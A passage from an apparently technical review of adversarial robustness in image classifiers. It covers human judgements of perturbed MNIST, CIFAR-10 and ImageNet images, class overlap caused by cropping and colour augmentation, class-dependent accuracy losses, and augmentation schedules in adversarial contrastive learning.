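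A model can have a high robustness score and still mislabel these digits. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63 per cent of the time. On the hand-altered digits, they matched 12 per cent of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even where the picture has become another digit.

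Adversarial training made this failure more common. An ordinary network matched the new human label on 33 per cent of the images the program successfully changed at a budget of 0.3, while a network adversarially trained at that budget matched it on none.

Tramèr and colleagues use a simple dataset to explain how a network can ignore the features that define a class and still be accurate on ordinary test images. Suppose the sign of one feature, which is always +0.5 or −0.5, determines the true class. A second feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class in 95 per cent of the collected examples. A classifier that uses only the second feature is 95 per cent accurate, and no attack smaller than 1 can change its prediction. But an attacker with a budget of 0.6 can reverse the first feature, which changes the true class without affecting the classifier. On MNIST, the number of bright pixels may act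 like this second feature. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well and withstands changes of 0.4 per pixel, even though thickening a digit's strokes doesn't make it an 8.

Augmentation can weaken such accidental clues. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the networks' labels for the altered digits matched people's labels more often. At large budgets, these networks still matched people's labels less often than an ordinary network did.

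### Attacked photographs

For photographs, whether an attack changes what people see depends heavily on the model used to design it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people altered photographs from the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. Each photograph appeared for a fifth of a second, and longer viewing made little difference in follow-up tests. Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but changes designed with an adversarially trained network, at an ℓ2 budget of 30, stopped people from reporting the original class about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers targeted a particular new class, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance.

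A budget of 30 is ten times the one used to train that network. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of these photographs, it would change each value by about 20 colour steps. The same change per value on a CIFAR-10 image would have an ℓ2 length of about 4.3. Borji's participants still recognised 63 per cent of the images at a slightly greater length, 5. The images and tasks differ, but the contrast again suggests that the direction of a change matters at least as much as its length.

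Gaziv and colleagues also blended photographs with random images of the intended class, which had no effect on people's answers at any budget up to 30. This is further evidence that an image can move towards another class's mixtures without changing class. However, Gaziv and colleagues blended in individual images, while Kienitz and colleagues searched for the nearest mixture of thousands of images.

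The most effective network in the experiment needed a budget of at least 9, or about 6 colour steps per value, to make people choose the intended class more than 10 per cent of the time. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can change every value by 8 steps, so it could plausibly affect some people's judgements. According to Tramèr and colleagues, earlier researchers had found that changes of 25/255 could reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10. That is just below the critical radius of 27/255, so CIFAR-10 is still separable at a budget where attacks can change what people see.

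The best evidence at 8/255 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained the leading CIFAR-10 model and examined the 2,629 attacked test images it misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4 classified each image and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

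By this standard, 727 images were invalid, or about 7 per cent of the test set. In 39 per cent of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, so the attack seems to have produced a picture of another class. The rest showed no clear object. The model's other 1,902 failures, 72 per cent of the total, were still recognisable. Changes of class therefore explain some, but not most, of the gap between the leading model and perfect robustness.

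Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would correctly label 90.46 per cent of all the attacked test images, assuming they made no mistakes on the 7,371 images the model got right. This implies an average accuracy of about 64 per cent on the other 2,629. The three people did about 25 per cent worse on these than on the unattacked versions, so their accuracy on the originals was between 85 and 89 per cent. Some of their errors were therefore due to small or unclear photographs, not the attack.

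Using results from many training runs, the researchers also fitted formulas that relate robustness to model size and to the amount and quality of training data. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited computing power and perfect generated images. The agreement with the human estimate is suggestive, but the prediction goes far beyond any model trained so far, and the human estimate comes from three people who all worked on the project.

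*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) informally reports that CIFAR-100 attacks at 8/255 "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well as the model's prediction, but it gives no count.

### Robust networks as substitutes for people

Robust networks can label attacked images faster than people can, but their labels don't establish what people would see. Kienitz and colleagues used robust networks to label the critical points of CIFAR-10, and the four networks listed in their main text kept the original label for 79 to 94 per cent of the points.

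In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested how well adversarially robust networks predict human answers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two robust ImageNet classifiers would confidently give different labels. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on the pictures designed around it.

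Those figures are not as bad as they sound. On each picture, one of the two classifiers agrees with the person, so the average over all four has to be 50 per cent. The results for 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These models agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. The pictures were designed to be difficult and were not photographs altered within a budget, but the results still give good reason not to use a robust model's label in place of a human one.

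*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from images altered without changing a network's response. People recognised the class better in images made with a robust network than in those made with an ordinary one, but the changes that didn't affect the robust network still only partly matched the changes people ignore.

### Budgets and definitions that allow for a change of class

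The simplest remedy is to use a smaller budget for datasets where the usual one might change an image's class. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses 3/255 instead of 8/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of grey-scale images, partly for this reason. But a single budget for a whole dataset will be too large for some images unless it is small enough for the image whose class changes most easily.

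A budget can also vary from image to image. Let O(x) be the label people would give to a picture, with O(x) = ⊥ if they see no class in it. For an image x of class y, Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest change that produces another class as

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\,\|\Delta\|:\ O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\,\}$$

Some training methods, including one that Ding and colleagues published in 2019, already use a different budget for each image. The right budget, ε*(x), is hard to find because it depends on human judgement. The distance r′(x) to the nearest mixture is easy to compute, but as a substitute for ε*(x) it has the same weaknesses as R*.

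Even the correct ε*(x) would not solve the problem, because the same budget applies in every direction. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a goldfinch photograph in which a change of ℓ2 length 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. If the budget is above 19, the classifier must label the pineapple a goldfinch, but if it is below 19, the classifier may still fail on slightly stronger noise that leaves the bird plainly visible.

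A better measure of distance would place every picture of a goldfinch closer to this one than any picture of something else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because a nearest-neighbour classifier using that measure could solve the task with one labelled example of each class.

The remaining option is to let the correct label change with the picture. Robust accuracy then becomes

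$$\Pr_x\big[\,g(x')=O(x')\ \text{ for all } x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)\ \text{ with } O(x')\neq\bot\,\big]$$

The classifier now has to label every recognisable picture in the perturbation set as people would, instead of always giving the original label. Overlapping perturbation sets no longer force an error, because the classifier can label a shared picture by what it shows.

This definition can greatly change a model's score. Within the budget, the certified MNIST network never changes its answer for 87 per cent of the digits, but a person could change the class of 88 per cent of the digits tested by hand. If those digits are representative, at least 75 per cent of all the digits are in both groups. The network is wrong about some altered version of each of these, so its accuracy under the new definition is at most 25 per cent.

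The drawback is that people have to label the altered pictures, and an attack may try many of them for every image. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore propose the more modest change of removing invalid images from the benchmark after the attack. This raises their model's score from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent and the estimate for people from 90.46 to 96.46 per cent. But they checked only images that the model had got wrong, so removing some of them could only raise its score. Attacks on another model would produce different pictures, which people would also have to judge.

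## How can random cropping make images of different classes indistinguishable?

A random crop can remove everything that distinguishes two photographs. If a bird and a cat are each photographed in front of a white wall, small crops from the corners of the two photographs may both be plain white and therefore identical. Often the crops still have different pixels, but neither shows the animal named in its label. The evidence on identical crops comes mainly from distances measured on CIFAR-10, and the evidence on missing content comes mainly from per-class accuracy on ImageNet.

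### How two photographs become the same white square

In the strongest setting that Luo and colleagues used, a crop may be as small as about 10 × 10 pixels. Suppose the bird photograph is white in its top left corner and the cat photograph is white in its top right. The originals may be almost 1 apart in ℓ∞, because a dark feather in one photograph lies where the other shows white wall. Suppose the program cuts a white patch from each photograph and enlarges it to 32 × 32. Each new pixel is a weighted average of white pixels, so it is also white. This produces two identical white images, one labelled "bird" and the other "cat". The distance between them is 0, so no classifier can get both right.

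Cropping also brings photographs closer together when they have no plain white regions. The ℓ∞ distance between two full CIFAR-10 images is the largest of 3,072 differences, but between two 10 × 10 patches it is the largest of only 300. The crops probably leave out the few pixels that kept the photographs far apart. The two patches can also come from different positions. A 10 × 10 window fits into a 32 × 32 image in 23 × 23 = 529 positions, so there are about 280,000 pairs of patches for two photographs, and only one pair has to match. Enlarging the patches by averaging can't increase the largest difference between them.

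Pad-and-crop is much less likely to make images of different classes indistinguishable. It has 81 possible crop positions, which give 162 versions of each photograph with mirroring, and every version keeps most of the original pixels at their original size. Versions of two different photographs can therefore match only if large parts of the photographs match.

### Changes to brightness, contrast and colour

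Suppose a brightness change multiplies every value in an image by a factor b. If two images x and z receive the same factor, and no value has to be cut off at 1, the distance between them changes by that factor too:

$$\|bx-bz\|_\infty=b\,\|x-z\|_\infty$$

A contrast change with factor c moves each value v towards or away from the image's average brightness m, to m + c(v − m). For two images with the same average, this multiplies the distance by c. The lowest factor in the strongest setting is 0.6 for both changes, and together they shrink the distance to 36 per cent of the original. The closest two training images of different classes in CIFAR-10 are 54 colour steps apart. If they had the same average brightness and both received the lowest factors, they would be about 19 steps apart, just over the 16 steps at which their perturbation sets meet.

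But the program draws the factors separately for each image, and unequal factors can cancel a difference completely. A patch of pale sky of value 0.9 and a patch of grey wall of value 0.6 are 0.3 apart. Multiplying the sky by 0.8 and the wall by 1.2 makes both 0.72. Other draws would push the patches further apart, but the classwise distance depends only on the closest pair.

Brightness changes can also make identical crops different. Multiplying the brightness of a white crop by 0.8 turns it light grey. In the strongest setting, about 60 per cent of white crops stay white, because the program skips the colour changes a fifth of the time and, when it applies them, half of the brightness factors are 1 or more. A black crop always stays black because its pixel values are 0, and multiplying 0 by any factor gives 0.

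Grayscale conversion replaces the red, green and blue values of a pixel with one weighted average. With the common weights of 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, a reddish patch (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) and a greenish patch (0.2, 0.506, 0.2) become practically the same grey, about 0.38, although they were 0.6 apart in ℓ∞. The colours only match if the program converts both images. If it converts each independently with a probability of 0.2, it converts both in 4 per cent of pairs.

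### The smallest distance after augmentation

To measure the combined effect, Luo and colleagues augmented every CIFAR-10 training image 50 times and looked for the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two augmented images with different labels. With mirroring and pad-and-crop, this distance stayed above 16/255, which is twice the usual attack budget. It fell close to zero with the harsher set of augmentations from contrastive learning.

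Fifty copies of each of 50,000 images make 2.5 million images and about 2.8 trillion pairs with different labels, 2,500 times as many such pairs as in the original training set. The extra pairs alone could lower the minimum distance, but they don't explain the contrast between the two recipes, since the milder one also produces many versions of each image.

Luo and colleagues suggest completely white or black regions as one possible cause, and they show training images from different classes that could produce pure white or pure black crops. They did not count how many of the close pairs came from such regions.

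They also varied the augmentation strength with a single number s between 0 and 1. The program mirrors half the images at every strength, and the other settings change in proportion to s. The crop may keep as little as 1 − 0.9s of the image's area. The table gives the settings at five strengths, calculated from their published code.

| Strength s | Smallest crop, share of area | Smallest square crop | Chance of colour jitter | Brightness, contrast and saturation factors | Chance of grayscale |
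|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 32 × 32 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77.5% | 28 × 28 | 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 24 × 24 | 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 32.5% | 18 × 18 | 0.6 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 × 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.20 |

As Luo and colleagues reduced s, the distance between classes grew until they were separable again. Because s changes all the settings together, this experiment can't be used to work out how much each transformation contributes. Cropping probably matters most, since changing the colours alone will rarely make two whole photographs match, but confirming this would require varying the crop on its own.

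Pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar images are, so Luo and colleagues repeated the test using features from a pretrained AlexNet, an early image-classification network. They augmented each image 20 times, normalised the features and took the smallest ℓ2 distance between classes. This distance also became much smaller as s increased.

The AlexNet result adds less than it seems to, because a network gives identical images identical features. One pair of matching white crops would reduce the smallest distance to zero in features as well as in pixels. The average distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, in pixels or in features, would have shown whether augmentation brings most images closer together or only a few.

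### How many crops collide?

The near-zero minimum leaves open what share of the crops collide, and none of the papers cited here estimates that share.

The error caused by such collisions could be very small. Suppose the upper half of a photograph is white. Under the strongest setting, and counting only square crops, about 3 per cent of its crops would be entirely white. If 2 per cent of the photographs in every class were like this and no other photographs could produce a white crop, about 0.06 per cent of all crops would be white. A classifier that labelled every white crop "bird" would be correct for about a tenth of them. The collisions would therefore force an error of slightly under 0.06 per cent, even though the classwise distance would almost certainly be zero.

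The minimum, unlike the share, also depends on how many crops the program draws. A photograph with a white corner of only 12 × 12 pixels produces a white square crop about once in 2,500 draws, so the chance of at least one in 50 draws is 2 per cent. Luo and colleagues train for 1,000 passes through the data, and contrastive learning uses two copies of each image per pass, which makes 2,000 draws. If cropping stayed at full strength throughout, the chance would rise to about 55 per cent, but only about one in 2,500 of that photograph's crops would be white.

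The share of crops that matters under attack could be much larger, because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make two crops identical if they are up to 16 colour steps apart. Patches of clear sky, snow or smooth road from different photographs could easily be that close, especially after random brightness changes. One could measure the share by augmenting each training image once and counting the augmented images that are within 16/255 of one from another class. The matching method of Bhagoji and colleagues, applied to two classes at a time, would then give the lowest possible error on the augmented images.

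### Crops that no longer show the object

Small crops often miss the object. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so objects in classification datasets mostly lie near the centre of the image, as *Corner Cases* (2025) notes, and a crop from a corner is likely to show background. Two such crops, one of grass behind a horse and one of grass behind a deer, may be far apart in ℓ∞ because the blades of grass fall in different places, but neither shows which animal was in the photograph.

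Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, estimated how much of an ImageNet photograph a crop must keep to preserve its label information. They tested six popular types of pretrained network on crops of different sizes. On average, crops lost their label information when they kept less than about 30 per cent of the image. For some classes 8 per cent was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50 per cent.

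These thresholds are the closest we have to an estimate of how many crops lose their content. The standard ImageNet recipe picks each crop's size uniformly between 8 and 100 per cent of the image's area, so about 24 per cent of crops keep less than 30 per cent of the image, and about 46 per cent keep less than half. Some of these crops still show the object clearly, so not all of them are unusable, but the figures suggest that missing content is far more common than pairs of identical white squares.

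A network may also recognise a crop that a person could not. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) trained and tested networks on only the top left 20 × 20 pixels of each image, a region without the object's features. On all six datasets, accuracy was at least twice what guessing would give. It was about 27.8 per cent on one dataset, where guessing would give 5 per cent, and about 17.7 per cent on Yale Faces, a collection of portraits, where guessing would give 6.66 per cent. The background alone can therefore differ between classes, and a network that learns from such crops can keep its training error low by relying on it.

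Balestriero and colleagues give a short proof that training on wrongly labelled crops must distort what a network learns. Let f* be the function that gives every picture its true label, f_θ the trained network and T_α(x) a crop of image x with random settings α. The crop keeps the image's original label y. If some crops no longer deserve their labels, but the network fits all the labels perfectly, then

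$$\sum_{(x,y)}\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big\|y-f^*(T_\alpha(x))\big\|^2>0,\qquad \sum_{(x,y)}\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big\|y-f_\theta(T_\alpha(x))\big\|^2=0$$

and so f_θ can't equal f*. The argument covers crops that have lost the object but are still distinguishable, like the patches of grass. It doesn't cover the white squares, because no network can fit two different labels for the same picture, and the second sum can't then be zero.

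### Accuracy class by class

If cropping makes some classes look alike, accuracy on those classes should fall as the crops get smaller, even if average accuracy rises. Balestriero and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50, a widely used network design, on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with different minimum crop sizes, averaging the results over 20 networks for each setting. Compared with training on uncropped images, allowing crops as small as 8 per cent of the image raised average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68 to 46 per cent for "barn spider" and from 62 to 40 per cent for "academic gown".

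Few classes clearly lost accuracy. Balestriero and colleagues tested statistically whether cropping improved accuracy for each class. They could reject that claim for 4.5 per cent of classes at 95 per cent confidence and for 2.6 per cent at 99 per cent. The second figure is more convincing because a test at 95 per cent confidence can be wrong by chance for up to 5 per cent of classes. The effect also depends on the network. At 95 per cent confidence, the share was 1.0 per cent for a vision transformer and 0.1 per cent for ConvNeXt-Tiny, both newer designs.

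The harm can carry over to another task. Balestriero and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer to recognise the 10,000 classes of iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. Random cropping during the ImageNet training lowered accuracy on one of those classes from 70 to 30 per cent.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, asked which classes the network confuses and whether its answers are really wrong. They trained ten ResNet-50 networks for each of ten minimum crop areas between 8 and 99 per cent. For each class k, they measured the drop from its best accuracy at any crop setting to its accuracy with the smallest crops:

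$$\Delta_k=\max_a A_k(a)-A_k(8\%)$$

Here A_k(a) is the accuracy on class k when crops keep at least a fraction a of the image. The drop can't be negative, and taking the best of ten settings slightly overestimates it on average, so small values are weak evidence of a real drop.

Lowering the minimum crop size from 60 to 8 per cent reduced the networks' accuracy on the 50 most affected classes from 59.11 to 53.93 per cent. Accuracy on the other 950 classes rose from 75.47 to 77.99 per cent, so the overall average still rose, from 74.65 to 76.79 per cent.

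Much of the apparent harm comes from the labels, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label even if it shows several things. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also used a set of labels from 2020, which includes every answer that a group of models proposed and people judged plausible. With these labels, accuracy on the 50 most affected classes fell by 1 percentage point instead of 5. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11.

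The supplement to *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* lists the drops in accuracy for individual classes. Under the original labels, "barn spider" lost 15 points and "academic gown" lost 13. Under the multiple labels, "barn spider" lost none and "academic gown" lost 1. But the drop for "Siberian husky" only shrank from 11 points to 9, and the drop for "tobacco shop" grew from 8 to 11. Ambiguous labels therefore explain the most striking examples, but not all of them.

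Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions that became more frequent with smaller crops into four types. They left out animals because animal labels are less reliable. The table gives the share of each type and one example. The last column shows how often the people who reviewed the labels accepted the second name for images of the first class.

| Type of confusion | Share | Example | Increase in this confusion | Images that fit both names |
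|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained (similar objects) | 53% | "frying pan" taken for "wok" | 3.4 points | 9% |
| Co-occurring (objects seen together) | 21% | "academic gown" taken for "mortarboard" | 18.4 points | 72% |
| Ambiguous (nearly the same meaning) | 16% | "sunglass" taken for "sunglasses" | 13.0 points | 87% |
| Unrelated | 10% | "bath towel" taken for "pillow" | 4.4 points | 0% |

Labeling a "sunglass" image as "sunglasses" is hardly a mistake. Confusions between similar or unrelated objects are more serious, and cropping can plausibly cause them by removing the parts that differ. A frying pan with its handle cropped out looks much like a cropped wok, and a close-up of a towel may show the same white cloth as a close-up of a pillow.

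The proposed mechanism fits the data less well for objects that appear together. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that cropping a photograph labelled "academic gown" may leave only the mortarboard, the flat cap worn with the gown, so the network learns to call the cap a gown. But in their measurements, networks called gowns "mortarboard" more often with smaller crops, and called mortarboards "academic gown" less often than at some milder settings. Perhaps crops from photographs labelled "mortarboard" often show only the gown, which takes up more of the picture.

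Unequal class sizes may determine which of two similar classes loses accuracy under stronger cropping. Of the 104 ImageNet classes with fewer than the usual 1,300 training images, 21 per cent were among the most affected, compared with at most 10 per cent of all classes. But the average accuracy of these smaller classes fell by only 0.6 points.

A drop in a class's accuracy doesn't by itself prove that cropping made the images overlap. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small, doesn't alter images, yet Balestriero and colleagues found that many more classes failed to improve in accuracy with weight decay than with cropping. At 95 per cent confidence, weight decay failed to improve 30.3 per cent of classes for ResNet-50 and 78.8 per cent for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Changes in how often a network confuses particular classes are therefore better evidence of overlap than drops in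 accuracy.

Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, also found large differences in accuracy between classes without augmentation. On average, random cropping widened the gap between the best and worst classes by only 1.0 percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by 0.5 or 0.6 points on three other datasets. On ImageNet it narrowed the gap by 3.0 points. Classes like "barn spider" could still have large losses, because a class in the middle of the range can lose 20 points without changing the gap.

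### Which classes should be cropped less?

Balestriero and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of accuracy in some classes by not cropping their images, but those classes still lost accuracy at about the same rate. They concluded that cropping nearly all the other classes was enough to bias the whole network.

Kirichenko and colleagues offer a different explanation. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". A network trained on such crops learns to label photographs of wheels "car", so its accuracy on the "wheel" class falls. Leaving the wheel photographs uncropped doesn't help, because the misleading crops come from photographs of cars.

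They therefore looked for classes that the network wrongly predicted more often as crops got smaller. For each of these classes, they chose the crop size that gave the fewest total errors, counting both images of the class that the network missed and images of other classes that it assigned to the class. All other classes kept the standard minimum of 8 per cent. The table compares this with other policies, using the original labels.

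| Cropping policy | All 1,000 classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8% of the image, every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| At least 60% of the image, every class | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| No random crops for classes that lose accuracy | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Adjusted crops for 10 classes named wrongly more often | 76.70% | 54.99% | 77.84% |
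| The same for 30 classes | 76.70% | 55.48% | 77.82% |
| The same for 50 classes | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

Adjusting the crops for 50 classes raised accuracy on the most affected classes by 2.4 points and lowered the overall average by only 0.1. That gain is almost half of what those classes would gain if every class had milder crops. Adjusting the crops for only ten classes raised a small vision transformer's accuracy on its most affected classes from 52.28 to 55.49 per cent. Leaving the harmed classes uncropped lowered their accuracy by almost 11 points, presumably because their training images were less varied.

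These results support the idea that crops from one class harm another, since changing the crops for as few as 1 per cent of the classes had a measurable effect. The gain may be smaller on new photographs, because Kirichenko and colleagues used the same validation images to choose the classes, set the crop sizes and measure the improvement. The gain was also smaller with the multiple labels, from 70.66 to 72.28 per cent at best. The adjusted crops have to be used from the start of training. When they were applied only in five extra passes at the end, accuracy on the affected classes fell slightly, to 53.4 per cent.

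Jiang and colleagues instead kept the same crops and gave classes with low accuracy more weight during training. On ImageNet, this raised average accuracy on the worst tenth of classes from 35.9 to 36.7 per cent. Reweighting can move mistakes from one class to another, but it can't recover an object that a crop has removed.

In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) added labels for the transformation applied to each image and trained a ResNet-50 to predict them along with the image's class. On ImageNet, ordinary adversarial training increased the standard deviation of error rates across classes on unaltered images from 15.65 to 17.78 points, and the extra labels reduced it to 16.76. They cite the harm that cropping does to some classes as part of their motivation, but they didn't vary the crops, so it remains untested whether such labels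 would help when a crop leaves out the object.

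## How does augmentation strength change adversarial robustness?

Strong augmentation lowers the robustness of networks that learn without labels, but some strong augmentations raise it in supervised adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, halving the augmentation strength of one contrastive method raised its robust accuracy from 37.62 to 41.79 per cent. Pasting patches of one photograph into another, which also alters images heavily, raised a supervised network's robust accuracy from 54.44 to 57.50 per cent. Class overlap may explain part of the harm in the contrastive case, but other effects of strong cropping could also explain it.

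### Why contrastive learning needs overlap within a class

Contrastive learning trains an encoder g, a network that turns each picture into a list of features. For each training image, the program makes two random augmented copies, x and x⁺, known as a positive pair. It also takes M augmented copies of other images, known as negatives. Training minimises the InfoNCE loss, which Luo and colleagues write as

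$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(g(x),g(x^+))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(g(x),g(x_m^-))/\tau\big)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose τ is 0.5 and there are two negatives, whose similarities to x are 0.1 and 0.3. If the similarity of the positive pair rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the loss falls from 0.71 to −0.69.

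This loss doesn't use labels. On CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the negatives for a horse are other horses, so the loss pushes their features apart too. Horses still end up with similar features. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, the theory developed by HaoChen and colleagues (2021) and Wang and colleagues (2022) attributes this to overlap between augmented copies. For example, small crops of the brown flanks in photographs of a standing horse and a galloping horse may look almost the same, so the encoder has to give them almost the same features. Training also makes the features of each crop similar to those of other crops from the same photograph, so the two whole horses end up with similar features. With very mild augmentation, copies of the two photographs never look alike, so nothing links them.

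Deer and horses both have brown flanks, so a crop of a flank can link the two classes. Strong augmentation should therefore help contrastive learning only if it creates much more overlap within classes than between them.

Adversarial contrastive learning adds an attack. Without labels, the attacker can't aim for a wrong class, so it changes every picture within the budget to make the contrastive loss as large as possible:

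$$\max_{\delta,\,\delta^+,\,\delta_m^-\in\Delta}\ \ell_{\mathrm{NCE}}\big(x+\delta,\ x^++\delta^+,\ \{x_m^-+\delta_m^-\};\,g\big)$$

The attack can make any change in the set Δ. This makes overlap between classes more likely, because the attack can turn two similar crops from different classes into the same picture.

### Robustness at a fixed strength

Luo and colleagues started from ACL, a 2020 method that trains an encoder on the sum of the ordinary and the adversarial contrastive loss. ACL uses separate normalisation layers for unaltered and attacked images but shares all the encoder's other parameters between them. To test the trained encoder, they froze it, trained a linear classifier on its features with the true labels, and ran AutoAttack.

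With full-strength augmentations (s = 1), ACL reached a robust accuracy of 37.62 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.23 per cent for supervised adversarial training. Their clean accuracies were 79.32 and 84.35 per cent, respectively. In ordinary training, contrastive and supervised networks differ by less than one percentage point in clean accuracy on this dataset, so the lack of labels alone doesn't obviously explain a robustness gap of nearly nine points.

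Lowering s to 0.5 raised robust accuracy to 41.79 per cent, closing almost half of the gap. Clean accuracy fell as s decreased, as expected if milder crops no longer link images of the same class. Luo and colleagues considered 0.5 roughly the best compromise but concluded that no fixed strength would be enough.

### Lowering the strength during training

Their solution was to start with strong augmentation and weaken it in steps. They call the method DYNACL. At pass t through the data, out of T in total, the strength is

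$$s(t)=1-\Big\lfloor\frac{t}{K}\Big\rfloor\cdot\frac{K}{T}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With T = 1,000 and K = 50, the strength drops by 0.05 every 50 passes. It reaches 0.5 halfway through training and 0.05 for the last 50 passes, when even the smallest crop keeps 95.5 per cent of the image. The early passes are meant to build features that group similar images, and the later ones to make those features robust on images that look like the test set.

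The method also shifts weight from the ordinary loss to the adversarial loss as the strength falls:

$$\mathcal{L}(t)=(1-w(t))\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}}+(1+w(t))\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}},\qquad w(t)=\lambda\,(1-s(t))$$

With λ = 2/3, the two losses have equal weight at the start, but by the end the adversarial loss has about 4.5 times the weight of the ordinary one.

An extended version, DYNACL++, adds a short training stage with pseudo-labels. It groups the training images by their features using k-means clustering and uses each image's group as its pseudo-label. It trains a linear classifier on these labels for 10 passes, then trains the whole network on them for 25 passes using TRADES. It uses true labels only afterwards, to train the final linear classifier.

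| Training on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, full strength throughout | 37.62% | 79.32% |
| ACL with pseudo-label stage | 43.24% | 77.40% |
| DYNACL (falling strength, reweighted loss) | 45.04% | 77.41% |
| DYNACL++ without reweighting | 44.81% | 77.83% |
| DYNACL++ | 46.46% | 79.81% |
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23% | 84.35% |

DYNACL++ slightly exceeded the supervised network in robust accuracy, though its clean accuracy was 4.5 points lower. It trained in 30.3 hours, compared with 32.7 for ACL on the same graphics card. On CIFAR-100 it raised robust accuracy from 15.68 to 20.05 per cent, still below the 23.27 per cent of supervised training.

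### What caused the gain?

The falling strength and the reweighted loss both contributed to the 7.4-point gain from ACL to DYNACL, and the table has no run with the falling strength alone. With the pseudo-label stage in place, the falling strength raised robust accuracy by about 1.6 points, from 43.24 to 44.81 per cent, and the reweighting added another 1.7. Another run with constant strength and the pseudo-label stage reached only 40.76 per cent, and using it as the baseline would make the effect of the falling strength larger. DYNACL also uses two techniques from newer contrastive methods, but these hardly affected robustness, as it reached 44.92 per cent without them.

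The exact shape of the schedule seems to matter little. Varying the step length K from 1 to 100 passes changed robust accuracy by at most 0.7 points. When Luo and colleagues stopped lowering the strength at 0.3, where crops keep at least 73 per cent of the image, robust accuracy was 45.89 per cent instead of 46.46.

Adversarial training with true labels also appears to repair much of the damage from strong augmentation. When the whole network, and not just a linear classifier, is trained this way for 25 passes, ACL reaches 49.46 per cent and DYNACL 50.54, which narrows the gap between them from 7.4 points to 1.1.

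Even if falling strength were responsible for the entire gain, that wouldn't prove that class overlap had caused the problem. Milder augmentation also makes the training images more like the test images, which nobody crops or recolours. Luo and colleagues measured this difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For augmented training images x and x′ and test images z and z′, it is given by

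$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,z)]$$

where k is a similarity score that falls towards 0 as two images move apart. If the two collections have the same distribution, the three terms cancel. The discrepancy was about six times as large with the strong contrastive augmentations as with mirroring and pad-and-crop. Adversarial perturbations alone produced only a small one.

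Luo and colleagues support this second explanation with a theorem. Let ρ be a limit on the transport cost between the augmented and the test distribution, meaning the lowest average cost of turning one into the other. With high probability, the average test loss satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{test}}[\ell(x)]\le\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{aug}}\Big[\sup_{x}\{\ell(x)-\gamma\,c(x,x_0)\}\Big]+\epsilon_n$$

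The middle term is the loss on augmented training images x₀ when an attacker may move each one anywhere, subject to a penalty of γ times the cost c of the move. The last term is an error from having only n samples. The right-hand side is only an upper limit, so a larger ρ allows for a higher test loss but doesn't imply one. The theorem therefore doesn't establish Luo and colleagues' conclusion that a large gap between training and test images makes a network generalise worse.

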